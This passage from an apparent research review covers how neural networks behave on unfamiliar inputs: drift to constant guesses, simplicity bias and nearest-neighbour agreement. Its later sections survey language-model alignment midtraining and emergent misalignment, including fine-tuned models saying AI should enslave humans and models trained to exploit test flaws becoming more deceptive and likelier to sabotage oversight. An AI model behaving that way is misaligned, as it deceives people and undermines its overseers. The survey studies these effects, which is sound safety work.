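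Kang and colleagues also prove a simplified version for deep ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. After training by gradient descent with very small steps, each layer of such a network passes on little more than the component of its input in a single direction. If the average feature vector of unfamiliar inputs has only a small component in that direction at any layer, the final output is small. The theorem doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs have this property, but they expect it because training never adjusts the weights to such inputs. They also prove that a bias added at the output is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias therefore approximates the constant guess if these examples contain the classes in about the same proportions as the whole training set.

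Some unfamiliar inputs move predictions away from the constant guess. Images altered by an adversary to raise the loss did this, and they produced larger internal features than the originals. In a network that predicts age from photographs of faces, blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant guess, but adding isolated bright and dark pixels moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong signal if it contains a pattern that the weights respond to.

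The drift toward a constant guess also doesn't determine whether the label is right. If the classes are equally common, the constant guess gives them equal scores, and the label depends on whatever small differences remain. If 90% of training examples belong to class A, a network that has drifted all the way to the constant guess labels every distant input A. However, a designer can choose a loss whose constant guess is to abstain.

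### Scaling without limit and staying within bounds

The theorem about rising confidence and the observed drift are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues lengthen the input without limit while keeping its direction fixed. Kang and colleagues change the input's content but keep its size bounded, and their theory limits the length of inputs to 1.

A ReLU network without biases can become less or more confident far from its training data. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every unit's output by $\alpha$, so $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Suppose that, for a clear photograph, the correct class's logit is 8 higher than the only alternative's, which gives a confidence of 99.97%. Heavy noise reduces this lead to 0.2 and the confidence to 55%, close to the constant guess of 50% for two equally common classes. Multiplying the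 noisy image by 50 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. Scaling doesn't change the label, so it is just as likely to be wrong as before.

Hein and colleagues measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images and on scaled ones. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained in the usual way on four datasets. The last column gives the median factor by which an image of random noise must be multiplied before the network's confidence reaches 99.9%.

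| Trained on | Familiar test images | Images from another dataset | Smoothed noise | Factor needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 82.1% (letters) | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (SVHN) | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (SVHN) | 61.4% | 9.9 |

Without scaling, the networks are less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as we would expect from the drift towards the constant guess. But they are still far more confident than that guess would be (about 10% for balanced data with ten classes and 1% for CIFAR-100), so the drift is often only partial.

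Noise images can also receive high confidence when their pixel values are within the permitted range. Most of the scaled noise images had values outside this range. When Hein and colleagues moved these values to the nearest permitted ones, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received confidence above 95%. The images aren't typical, because they came from a search for high confidence, but the search varied only one number per image.

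Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, without increasing the test error. Confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, stayed at 76.4%. The median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the training moved the overconfidence farther out along a ray but could not remove it.

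A network's architecture can change what it predicts far from its training data. *Layer normalisation*, which most transformers use, rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so enlarging the input no longer enlarges the scores indefinitely. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about divergence to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation. They add that drifting to a plausible average may in some respects be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to suspect it than a wildly wrong number.

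### Training examples as weighted votes

A theorem that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 connects a network's prediction at a new input to its training examples. Let $\Theta$ stand for all of the network's weights and biases, and let $\nabla_\Theta f(x)$ be the list of rates at which the output at $x$ changes when we change each of them. The *gradient kernel* measures how similar two inputs are in this respect:

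$$K_t(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\Theta f(x, \Theta_t),\, \nabla_\Theta f(x', \Theta_t) \big\rangle ,$$

where $t$ is the training time and the angle brackets mean that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The theorem takes three steps, as Guo and colleagues present it:

1. With very small steps, gradient descent changes $\Theta$ at the rate $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \nabla_\Theta f(x_n)\, \ell'_n$, where $\ell'_n$ is the derivative of the loss on training example $x_n$ with respect to the output.
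2. By the chain rule, the output at a new input $x$ changes at the rate $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n K_t(x, x_n)\, \ell'_n$.
3. Adding up these changes over the training time $T$ gives

$$f(x, \Theta_T) = f(x, \Theta_0) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x, x_n)\, \ell'_n \, dt .$$

The prediction is thus the untrained network's output plus a contribution from each training example. The size of each contribution depends on the example's error during training and on its similarity to $x$ under the gradient kernel. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to random batches of examples and to common training methods such as Adam, with a remainder proportional to the step size. Their assumptions exclude ReLU, although several of their experiments use it.

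The formula explains both behaviours far from the data. As we scale up an input to a ReLU network, it eventually enters its last linear region, and from then on the derivatives with respect to the weights grow in proportion to the input's length. The training examples therefore have more influence on the prediction, whereas in an RBF network their influence fades. The derivative with respect to the output bias is 1 for every input. When the other parameters contribute almost no similarity between an input and the training examples, only the bias's contribution remains, and it shifts the prediction by the same constant for every such input.

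Distance under the gradient kernel can differ greatly from ordinary distance. Guo and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a circle from points in a disc just inside it. Both classes were common among the 100 training points nearest to a given point by ordinary distance. After training, most of the 100 nearest points under the gradient kernel shared the given point's label, so the network had in effect learned its own feature map.

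That map may not group unfamiliar inputs by class. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then plotted the gradients for all ten digits in two dimensions. The digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but none of the digits 5 to 9 did, even the 7s, which resemble 1s. The plot doesn't measure accuracy, and the network could not have labelled 5 to 9 correctly because it can only answer 0 to 4.

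Printed digits are a better test, because they belong to the same ten classes as the handwritten digits the network was trained on. The network classified printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well but often failed on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits were more similar to the handwritten ones under the gradient kernel. This result is rough, because there were only ten printed images per digit, and it doesn't show whether one could have predicted the failures before training.

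### The preference for simple features

Training also affects which features a network uses. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all values below zero belong to one class and all values above zero to the other. If the classes alternate over five intervals, the boundary needs four pieces.

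Researchers built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test inputs so that it no longer carried information about the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but its predictions didn't change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them. Networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was missing.

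The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the label depended on the vehicle.

As with the conflicting images in HappyFaces, the training data don't determine the label of a 0 above a truck. A network that uses only the digit treats this image like any other 0 and is as confident as usual. Its output doesn't drift towards the constant guess, because what is new about the image is in a part that doesn't affect the scores. If the correct label depends on the vehicle, the network is confidently wrong on every image where the two halves conflict.

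A search for the widest margin can't explain this preference, because a classifier that combined all the features would have a much wider margin than one that uses the simple feature alone. Shah and colleagues prove that gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the simple feature, even if the classes are much closer together in that feature than in the complex one. Their proof covers a network with one hidden layer and data with one simple feature, one complex feature and many irrelevant ones.

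The preference for simple features can even lower accuracy on familiar inputs. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings didn't change this. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on adversarially altered inputs, also left all the complex features unused.

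A preference for simple boundaries is often helpful, and may partly explain why real networks don't learn rules like "cat or dog XOR the pixel's colour". It does harm when the simple feature only happens to match the label in the training data. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a simple boundary based on colour separates white swans from most bears but fails on polar bears, for which the network would need to use shape.

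The evidence for simplicity bias comes largely from data designed to contain one very simple feature, and Shah and colleagues present the extension to real datasets as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but not for deeper ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of inputs are more complex for the model than others.

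## Do neural networks label unfamiliar images as their nearest neighbours would?

The guarantees for nearest neighbours would also apply to a trained network if it gave unfamiliar inputs the same labels as 1-NN. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because a network can match 1-NN on every training example and still put the boundary between two classes somewhere else. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2020) measured how often the two agree on unfamiliar images.

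### Nearest category generalization

*Nearest category generalization* (NCG) is the share of OOD inputs to which a network gives the label of their nearest training example. For OOD inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a network $f$,

$$\mathrm{NCG}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_{\mathrm{NN}(x_i)}\big],$$

where $y_{\mathrm{NN}(x)}$ is the label of the training example closest to $x$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels are equal and 0 otherwise.

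Yang and colleagues used two types of test. In the first, they left one class out of training and then tested the network on images of that class. If the missing class is "truck", the network can only choose among the remaining classes, all of which are wrong. For an unseen class, NCG therefore measures how closely the network's labels match those of 1-NN, not whether they are correct. Suppose the network labels a truck "car" because of its wheels, while 1-NN labels it "ship" because of a blue background. This disagreement lowers the NCG score, although most people would prefer the network's answer.

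The second type of test used corrupted images of known classes. These images have correct labels, so we can check whether the network is right as well as whether it agrees with 1-NN.

They also measured distance both between raw pixels and between the features of a trained network. The choice of distance affects NCG even if the network stays the same.

### Ordinary and robust training

Their main comparison was between ordinary networks and *adversarially robust* ones. Robust training tries to make a network keep its label when someone changes the input slightly. In its basic form, it looks for the most damaging change to each training example within a radius $r$ and trains the network on the changed version:

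$$\min_\Theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta), y_i\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\Theta$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are again the network's parameters and the training loss. The method only concerns inputs within $r$ of a training example, so there is no obvious reason for it to affect images of a class the network has never seen.

On CIFAR-10 with one class left out, ordinary networks agreed with 1-NN in pixel space on 24% of the images and robust networks on 34% to 37%, compared with 11% for a random guess among the other nine labels. In feature space, agreement was 82% for ordinary networks and 82% to 85% for robust networks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, agreement in pixel space was only 4% to 6%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

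Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks resemble a nearest-neighbour classifier on OOD data. Robust networks did agree with 1-NN more often than ordinary networks did, but in pixel space they still disagreed with it on almost two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images and at least 94% of the ImageNet images. In feature space the agreement is strong, but ordinary training already produces nearly all of it. A trained network's features tend to group images by class, so different ways of dividing the feature space probably give similar labels.

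Random guessing is also a low baseline, because two classifiers can agree often just by favouring the same label. Suppose a network and 1-NN each label half of the unseen trucks "car" and spread the other half evenly over the remaining eight classes. If the label one gives a truck is unrelated to the label the other gives it, they still agree on $0.5^2 + 8 \times 0.0625^2$, or 28%, of the trucks, far above the 11% expected from random guessing. So comparing training methods is more informative than comparing with random guessing, although robust training could also change how often a network uses each label.

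A network can have low agreement with nearest neighbours in pixel space because it is more accurate than they are. On familiar test images, two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ can agree on at most $1 - |a - b|$ of the images. In Park and colleagues' test, 1-NN on raw pixels was right on only 18% of CIFAR-10 images, so a network with 95% accuracy could agree with it on at most 23% of them, and would have to make more mistakes to exceed that limit.

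### Why the robustness radius is too small to explain the effect

The simplest explanation for the higher agreement would be that the OOD images lie within the radius around training examples where robust training keeps the label constant. Within that radius, a robust network gives the training example's label, and so does 1-NN if no other example is closer.

To check this, Yang and colleagues compared the distance from each OOD input to its nearest training example with the distance over which the network's label stays the same. They estimated the second distance by searching for the nearest adversarial example instead of relying on the radius used in training. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the OOD inputs were close enough for this explanation to apply. The true share may be even smaller, because a search can miss the nearest adversarial example and so overestimate the second distance.

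If robust training had changed the labels of only those inputs, agreement could have risen by at most about two percentage points. In pixel space on CIFAR-10, it rose by 10 to 13 points. Agreement tended to be higher for OOD inputs closer to the training set, but the robust networks also had an advantage on inputs far beyond the robustness radius.

The earlier example on a line shows how a local constraint can have such an effect. Class A ends at 1, class B starts at 5, and 1-NN puts its boundary at 3. Suppose ordinary training is equally likely to put the boundary anywhere in the gap. Robust training with a radius of 1 forces the network to label inputs up to 2 as A and inputs from 4 onwards as B, so the boundary must lie between 2 and 4. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, average agreement with 1-NN over the whole gap rises from 75% to 87.5%. Agreement also rises between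 2 and 4, from 62.5% to 75%, although no point there is within the radius of any training example. This happens because robust training rules out the boundaries closest to either class, which also disagree with 1-NN on the most inputs between 2 and 4.

Images have thousands of dimensions, so the example doesn't prove that the same thing happens in real networks. But it fits the conclusion of Yang and colleagues that this local training considerably affects a network's decision regions, the parts of input space that receive each label. It also fits the theory of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in which the most robust of the equally accurate classifiers gives points outside the support the labels of their nearest neighbours.

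The constraint can also do harm. If the true boundary is at 1.5, the robust network cannot learn it with a radius of 1, but an ordinary network might.

### Corrupted images

Yang and colleagues found that networks labelled corrupted images correctly more often when the label matched that of the nearest training example. This suggests that a match is a useful sign that the label is right.

But we should expect this pattern from almost any second classifier that does better than chance. Suppose a network is right on 80% of corrupted images in ten classes, 1-NN is right on 35%, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels. Both are right on 28% of the images, and they agree on the same wrong label on about 1.4%. The network is then right on 95% of the images where the two agree and on 74% of those where they disagree. So the pattern can arise even if the network doesn't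 use distance.

Disagreement with 1-NN is also weak evidence that the network is wrong. In this example, the network is right on most of the images where the two disagree, because 1-NN is the worse classifier. Using the nearest neighbour's label whenever they disagree would make the results much worse.

### Extending robustness across the Voronoi cell

If robust training with a small radius makes a network more like 1-NN, training over larger regions might strengthen the effect. The *Voronoi cell* of a training example is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training example. 1-NN gives every input in a cell that example's label, so a network that did the same in every cell would be identical to 1-NN.

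A single radius can't fill these cells well. If the closest examples with different labels are 2 apart, a radius above 1 makes their balls overlap, and any input in the overlap would need two labels. But an example that is 20 away from the nearest one with a different label could, by the half-margin argument, have a radius of almost 10. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried *sub-Voronoi* variants of robust training, which require the network to keep an example's label over part of its cell, so the region's size depends on the example's surroundings.

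These variants can bring a network closer to 1-NN on unseen classes, but they lower its accuracy on ordinary test images. If the regions grow until they fill the cells, the network makes all of 1-NN's mistakes on familiar images too. Many test images lie in the cell of a training example from the wrong class when we measure distance in pixels. A network can still classify them correctly if it doesn't rely on pixel distance, but not if it must assign the same label throughout each cell.

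Higher NCG is therefore a doubtful goal in pixel space. It would be more attractive with a distance under which 1-NN is accurate on the inputs we care about, but finding such a distance requires a good feature map, which involves assumptions of its own.

### Copying a category can take less data than recognising novelty

Yang and colleagues also prove that learning to predict an input's nearest category can be much easier than learning to detect whether the input is novel. For some problems with $C$ classes, on the order of $C \log C$ training examples are enough to label OOD inputs by their nearest category. Telling OOD inputs apart from familiar ones takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon$ examples, which can be far more if $\varepsilon$ is small.

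A simple case shows how these two numbers can arise. Suppose there are $C$ equally common classes, each in a tight cluster far from the others. A share $\varepsilon$ of each class belongs to a rare variety that lies slightly to one side of the main cluster. The OOD inputs also lie slightly to one side of a cluster, but in a different direction.

The learner needs only one example of each class to find the nearest category, because the clusters are far apart. With $C$ classes, the probability that $n$ examples miss at least one class is at most $C(1 - 1/C)^n$, which becomes small once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C \log C$. For ten classes, 51 examples bring this probability below 5%.

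The learner has to know what the rare varieties of a known class look like to tell an unusual member of that class from an OOD input. Each example shows the rare variety of a given class with probability $\varepsilon/C$, so the learner needs $C/\varepsilon$ examples on average to see it once. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, that is 10,000 examples.

So a learner may need far less data to name the nearest category consistently than to recognise that an input belongs to no known class. This difference in sample size doesn't establish whether a network trained on those data will assign the nearest category.

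### Networks and 1-NN on familiar inputs

Networks can also be compared with 1-NN on new inputs from the training distribution. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, divided the CIFAR-10 images into two classes, "animal" and "object", and deliberately mislabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. They then trained a network until it fitted all 50,000 training labels, including the wrong ones.

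Only 3% of the training labels were wrong, but the network labelled about 30% of the test cats "object" and treated other animals largely as before. It had reproduced the pattern of errors even though the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

The network behaved as if it drew each cat's label at random from the noisy training labels of cats. 1-NN does the same, because if the nearest neighbour of a test cat is another cat, the copied label is "object" 30% of the time. A Bayes classifier would instead label every cat "animal", the more likely label.

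Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general conjecture about when this happens. Let $L$ be a way of dividing inputs into groups, such as the ten original CIFAR-10 classes. They call $L$ *distinguishable* for a type of model if that model, trained on $n$ examples with the groups as labels, puts new inputs in the right group with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The *feature calibration* conjecture then says that for models that fit their training labels perfectly,

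$$(L(x), f(x)) \;\approx_\varepsilon\; (L(x), y),$$

where $x$ is a new input, $f(x)$ is the model's label and $y$ is a label drawn from the training distribution, noise included. The symbol means that no event differs in probability by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two sides. In other words, the model gives each label to about the right share of each group, although it may choose the wrong members of the group.

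They tested the conjecture in several ways:

- They mislabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. The share of mislabelled test images rose roughly in step with the rate in training, whereas the Bayes classifier would jump from 0 to 100% once the rate passed one half.
- They kept each CIFAR-10 class's label half of the time and otherwise replaced it with one of two other labels, with probabilities of 20% and 30%. The network reproduced this pattern on test images.
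- They looked at AlexNet, an older ImageNet network with an accuracy of 56.5%. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in the data, and AlexNet labelled 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, although it was wrong about 9% of dogs when deciding whether they were terriers.

Decision trees and kernel methods behaved similarly. The effect disappeared in the cat experiment when the network was a simple fully connected one, which can't tell cats from dogs well, or when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. It also disappears for k-NN and for ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, because a majority vote removes much of the noise.

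For 1-NN, they prove the conjecture under one extra condition: the nearest training example of a random new input must itself have almost the same distribution as a random input, with a difference of at most $\delta$. The argument is short:

1. If $L$ is distinguishable for 1-NN, a new input and its nearest training example are in the same group with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
2. We can therefore replace the group of the new input with the group of its neighbour, at a cost of at most $\varepsilon$.
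3. By the extra condition, the neighbour and its label look like a random input with its label, up to a difference of $\delta$. The two distributions in the conjecture therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon + \delta$.

Nakkiran and Bansal take this as evidence that networks have local properties similar to 1-NN's, but leave open whether one can justify this intuition formally.

The extra condition fails in an unseen region. On the line, every input in the left half of the gap has the same nearest training example, at the edge of class A. The nearest neighbours of the new inputs are therefore distributed very differently from a random sample of inputs, and $\delta$ is close to 1. Nakkiran and Bansal also limit their claims to familiar inputs. For example, they found that two networks trained on separate samples agree with each other about as often as each is correct, but warn that this property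 degrades on inputs from outside the training distribution.

Even on familiar inputs, the conjecture is about how groups of images are labelled, while NCG is about individual images. Suppose a network and 1-NN each label a random 30% of cats "object". They match perfectly by the standard of feature calibration, but if the two selections are independent, they give the same label to only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the cats. So feature calibration can hold despite the low agreement that Yang and colleagues found in pixel space.

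### Newer vision models

A short search found no vision models from 2025 or 2026 on which the same measurement had been made. The NCG figures come from experiments that began in 2020, and they may not hold for networks that learned their features from much larger and more varied image collections.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) varies the training method, as Yang and colleagues did, but tests how training affects the detection of OOD images. It compares 21 versions of a residual network and four vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection scores don't show whether a network gives OOD images their neighbours' labels.

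In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3, although the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s in the network's own features. This is the paper's only example of a label differing from the nearest class in feature space, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that it can happen even when distance is measured in features the network learned.

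Networks can also correctly label images that lie far from the training examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applied a nearest-neighbour outlier test to 1,345 radar images in the feature spaces of four trained networks. The test flagged between 45% and 94% of the images as outliers, depending on the network and the number of neighbours. Yet networks trained the same way classified these images very well on average.

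## Does distance from the training data predict how language models behave on new inputs?

A language model produces text instead of choosing a label from a list, so researchers studying its behaviour on new inputs usually have a judge, often another language model, label each response. The labels might be, for example, *aligned* (in line with what the developers intend) or *misaligned* (harmful, deceptive or power-seeking). If language models behaved like a nearest-neighbour classifier, training on aligned or misaligned behaviour would change their responses most on inputs similar to the training data and least on distant ones.

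### Alignment midtraining

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents (*pretraining*), then learn to be useful assistants (*post-training*). *Midtraining* is an extra stage between the two. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and co-authors tested whether midtraining on stories about AI systems changes a model's own behaviour.

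They made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens (words or word fragments), in which an AI system faces a choice and takes the aligned action. They trained another on the same number of documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. The documents came from an earlier study by Tice and co-authors and imitated news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. All three versions then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect.

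| Tests, from near to far | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a fictional scenario | aligned documents best, no midtraining second, misaligned documents worst |
| Chat | answer in conversations that invite deception, blackmail or harmful advice | the two midtrained versions similar on five of seven tests |
| Agentic | carry out tasks that tempt it to cheat or break rules secretly | no significant difference on average |

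Even among the multiple-choice questions, the effect was larger on those Tice and co-authors had used to generate the documents than on those from an AI safety textbook. The differences were also smaller than in the original study, where models scored about 75% after training on aligned documents and 60% after training on misaligned ones.

On every chat test, both midtrained versions scored at least as high as the version without midtraining, and on one test the misaligned documents led to better behaviour than the aligned ones. If the documents had merely lost their influence, both versions would have scored like the one without midtraining. Training on the topic therefore still had an effect in chat, although the difference between good and bad examples had faded. Korbak and co-authors suggest that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to the model.

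Distance may not be the only reason for the fading. On the chat and agentic tests, further reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers, affected the scores more than midtraining did. The reinforcement learning included coding, which is probably closer to some of the agentic tests than the stories are. The agentic average also combines opposite effects, since the version with aligned documents did best on two tests and worst on another.

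OpenAI presents these as early negative results for one model and one kind of document. Korbak and co-authors say that 340 million tokens may be too few, that training on such documents earlier might work better, and that midtraining may have made the models better at recognising tests.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its answers to questions that seem unrelated to the task. Jan Betley and co-authors reported this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, while the original model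 gave none. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* (2026) reports a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

*Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* (The Decoder, 2025) describes two controls. A model fine-tuned on the same tasks with secure code showed no misalignment, and neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for educational purposes. The misalignment therefore depended on the context as well as the insecure code. Fine-tuning on only 500 different examples had little effect. Misalignment increased when the model had to answer in code format, which made the questions more like the training data in form, though not in topic.

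In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on correct answers to the same questions didn't cause it. Rewarding a model for wrong answers through reinforcement learning also made it broadly misaligned. But when they rewarded a model for exploiting flaws in the tests of real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned.

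Some of the test questions are closer to the fine-tuning data than they seem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that the usual test set includes a question about how to make a quick buck, which is a familiar topic for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Almost a quarter of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used concern health, so a model fine-tuned on bad health advice is tested partly on the same topic.

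In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) removed test items from the same field as the fine-tuning data. They tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets on up to 3,202 items. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the test items alone don't explain the effect. They also found that two models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

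### Why a narrow lesson might spread

As with the red pixel, more than one rule fits the fine-tuning data. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful everywhere" both fit the examples, because no example shows how to answer other questions. Soligo and co-authors (2026) argue that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this claim rests on measures of efficiency and stability. If the claim is right, training favors one of several rules that fit the data, just as it favors simple features in image networks.

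Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule during fine-tuning. They compared pairs of runs in which one fitted the bad financial advice at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. With more than 200 test questions, the largest advantage was only about two to five points out of 100. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to find, but they tried only one model and one dataset.

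Wang and colleagues suggest what the general solution might consist of. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning. Strengthening the most influential one, which they call a "toxic persona", caused misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a feature that the model already uses for many kinds of text, it can change answers to questions far from the fine-tuning topic.

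Another explanation is that fine-tuning damages earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as erosion of safety alignment, and *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* makes a related argument. In that replication, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model said it would make kindness mandatory, which is odd but hardly malicious. However, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It showed no general misalignment before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as the fine-tuned ordinary version, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

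The persona explanation has problems too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in differently fine-tuned models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from the medical and insecure-code models had a similarity of −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. If the models shared one persona direction, removing it would have lowered the rate. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment an open question, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

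### Distance inside the model

Emergent misalignment reaches distant topics, but it affects some questions more than others. To see whether distance explains the differences, Li and colleagues used the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute from a prompt. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the activations over the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated how evil the responses were, from 0 to 100.

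In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the responses were more evil for prompts closer to the fine-tuning data. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score fell with every increase in distance. For the same models without fine-tuning, it averaged only −0.07, so the pattern isn't simply due to nearby prompts drawing evil answers from any model.

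The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single response. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. For three of the four datasets, all except insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

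They tested the role of format more directly by rewriting datasets without changing their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a program function that returns the same advice. Data formatted as code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than data formatted as advice, which is closer to the test questions.

The same distance was a poor predictor for small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues paraphrased questions or added random tokens at the end, the answers changed considerably, but the correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07. They also fitted a direction in activation space to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts, and it predicted better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. But finding that direction requires fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers first, so it can't be used as a warning beforehand.

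Zhang and colleagues measured how much each test prompt's activations overlap with the main directions in which the training prompts' activations vary. Test prompts with more overlap had activations that changed more similarly to those of the training prompts during fine-tuning. The overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity in one layer, but only 26% in a later layer. Averaging over all of the prompt's tokens instead of using the last one reduced the 84% to 25%. These results are about changes in activations, which need not correspond to changes in how harmful the answers are.

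### Topic and task

People tend to judge how related two questions are by their topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated topic from task in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all 12.

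Misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. A model fine-tuned on bad medical tutoring would tend to be more misaligned when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. Misalignment rates were also higher on prompts that left more room for a harmful but coherent answer.

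Real topics and tasks differ in many ways at once, so Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an artificial language where they could set topic similarity and task similarity separately. The trained behaviour spread more when either kind of similarity was higher, and task similarity had the stronger effect. The model was small, and "misaligned" meant only giving the second of two permitted answers, so the experiment concerns how a trained behaviour spreads, not harmfulness.

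Repairing the models depended much less on distance. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, even when both differed from those that had caused it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such rapid repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to restore alignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. After the lengths were matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

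### Reward models

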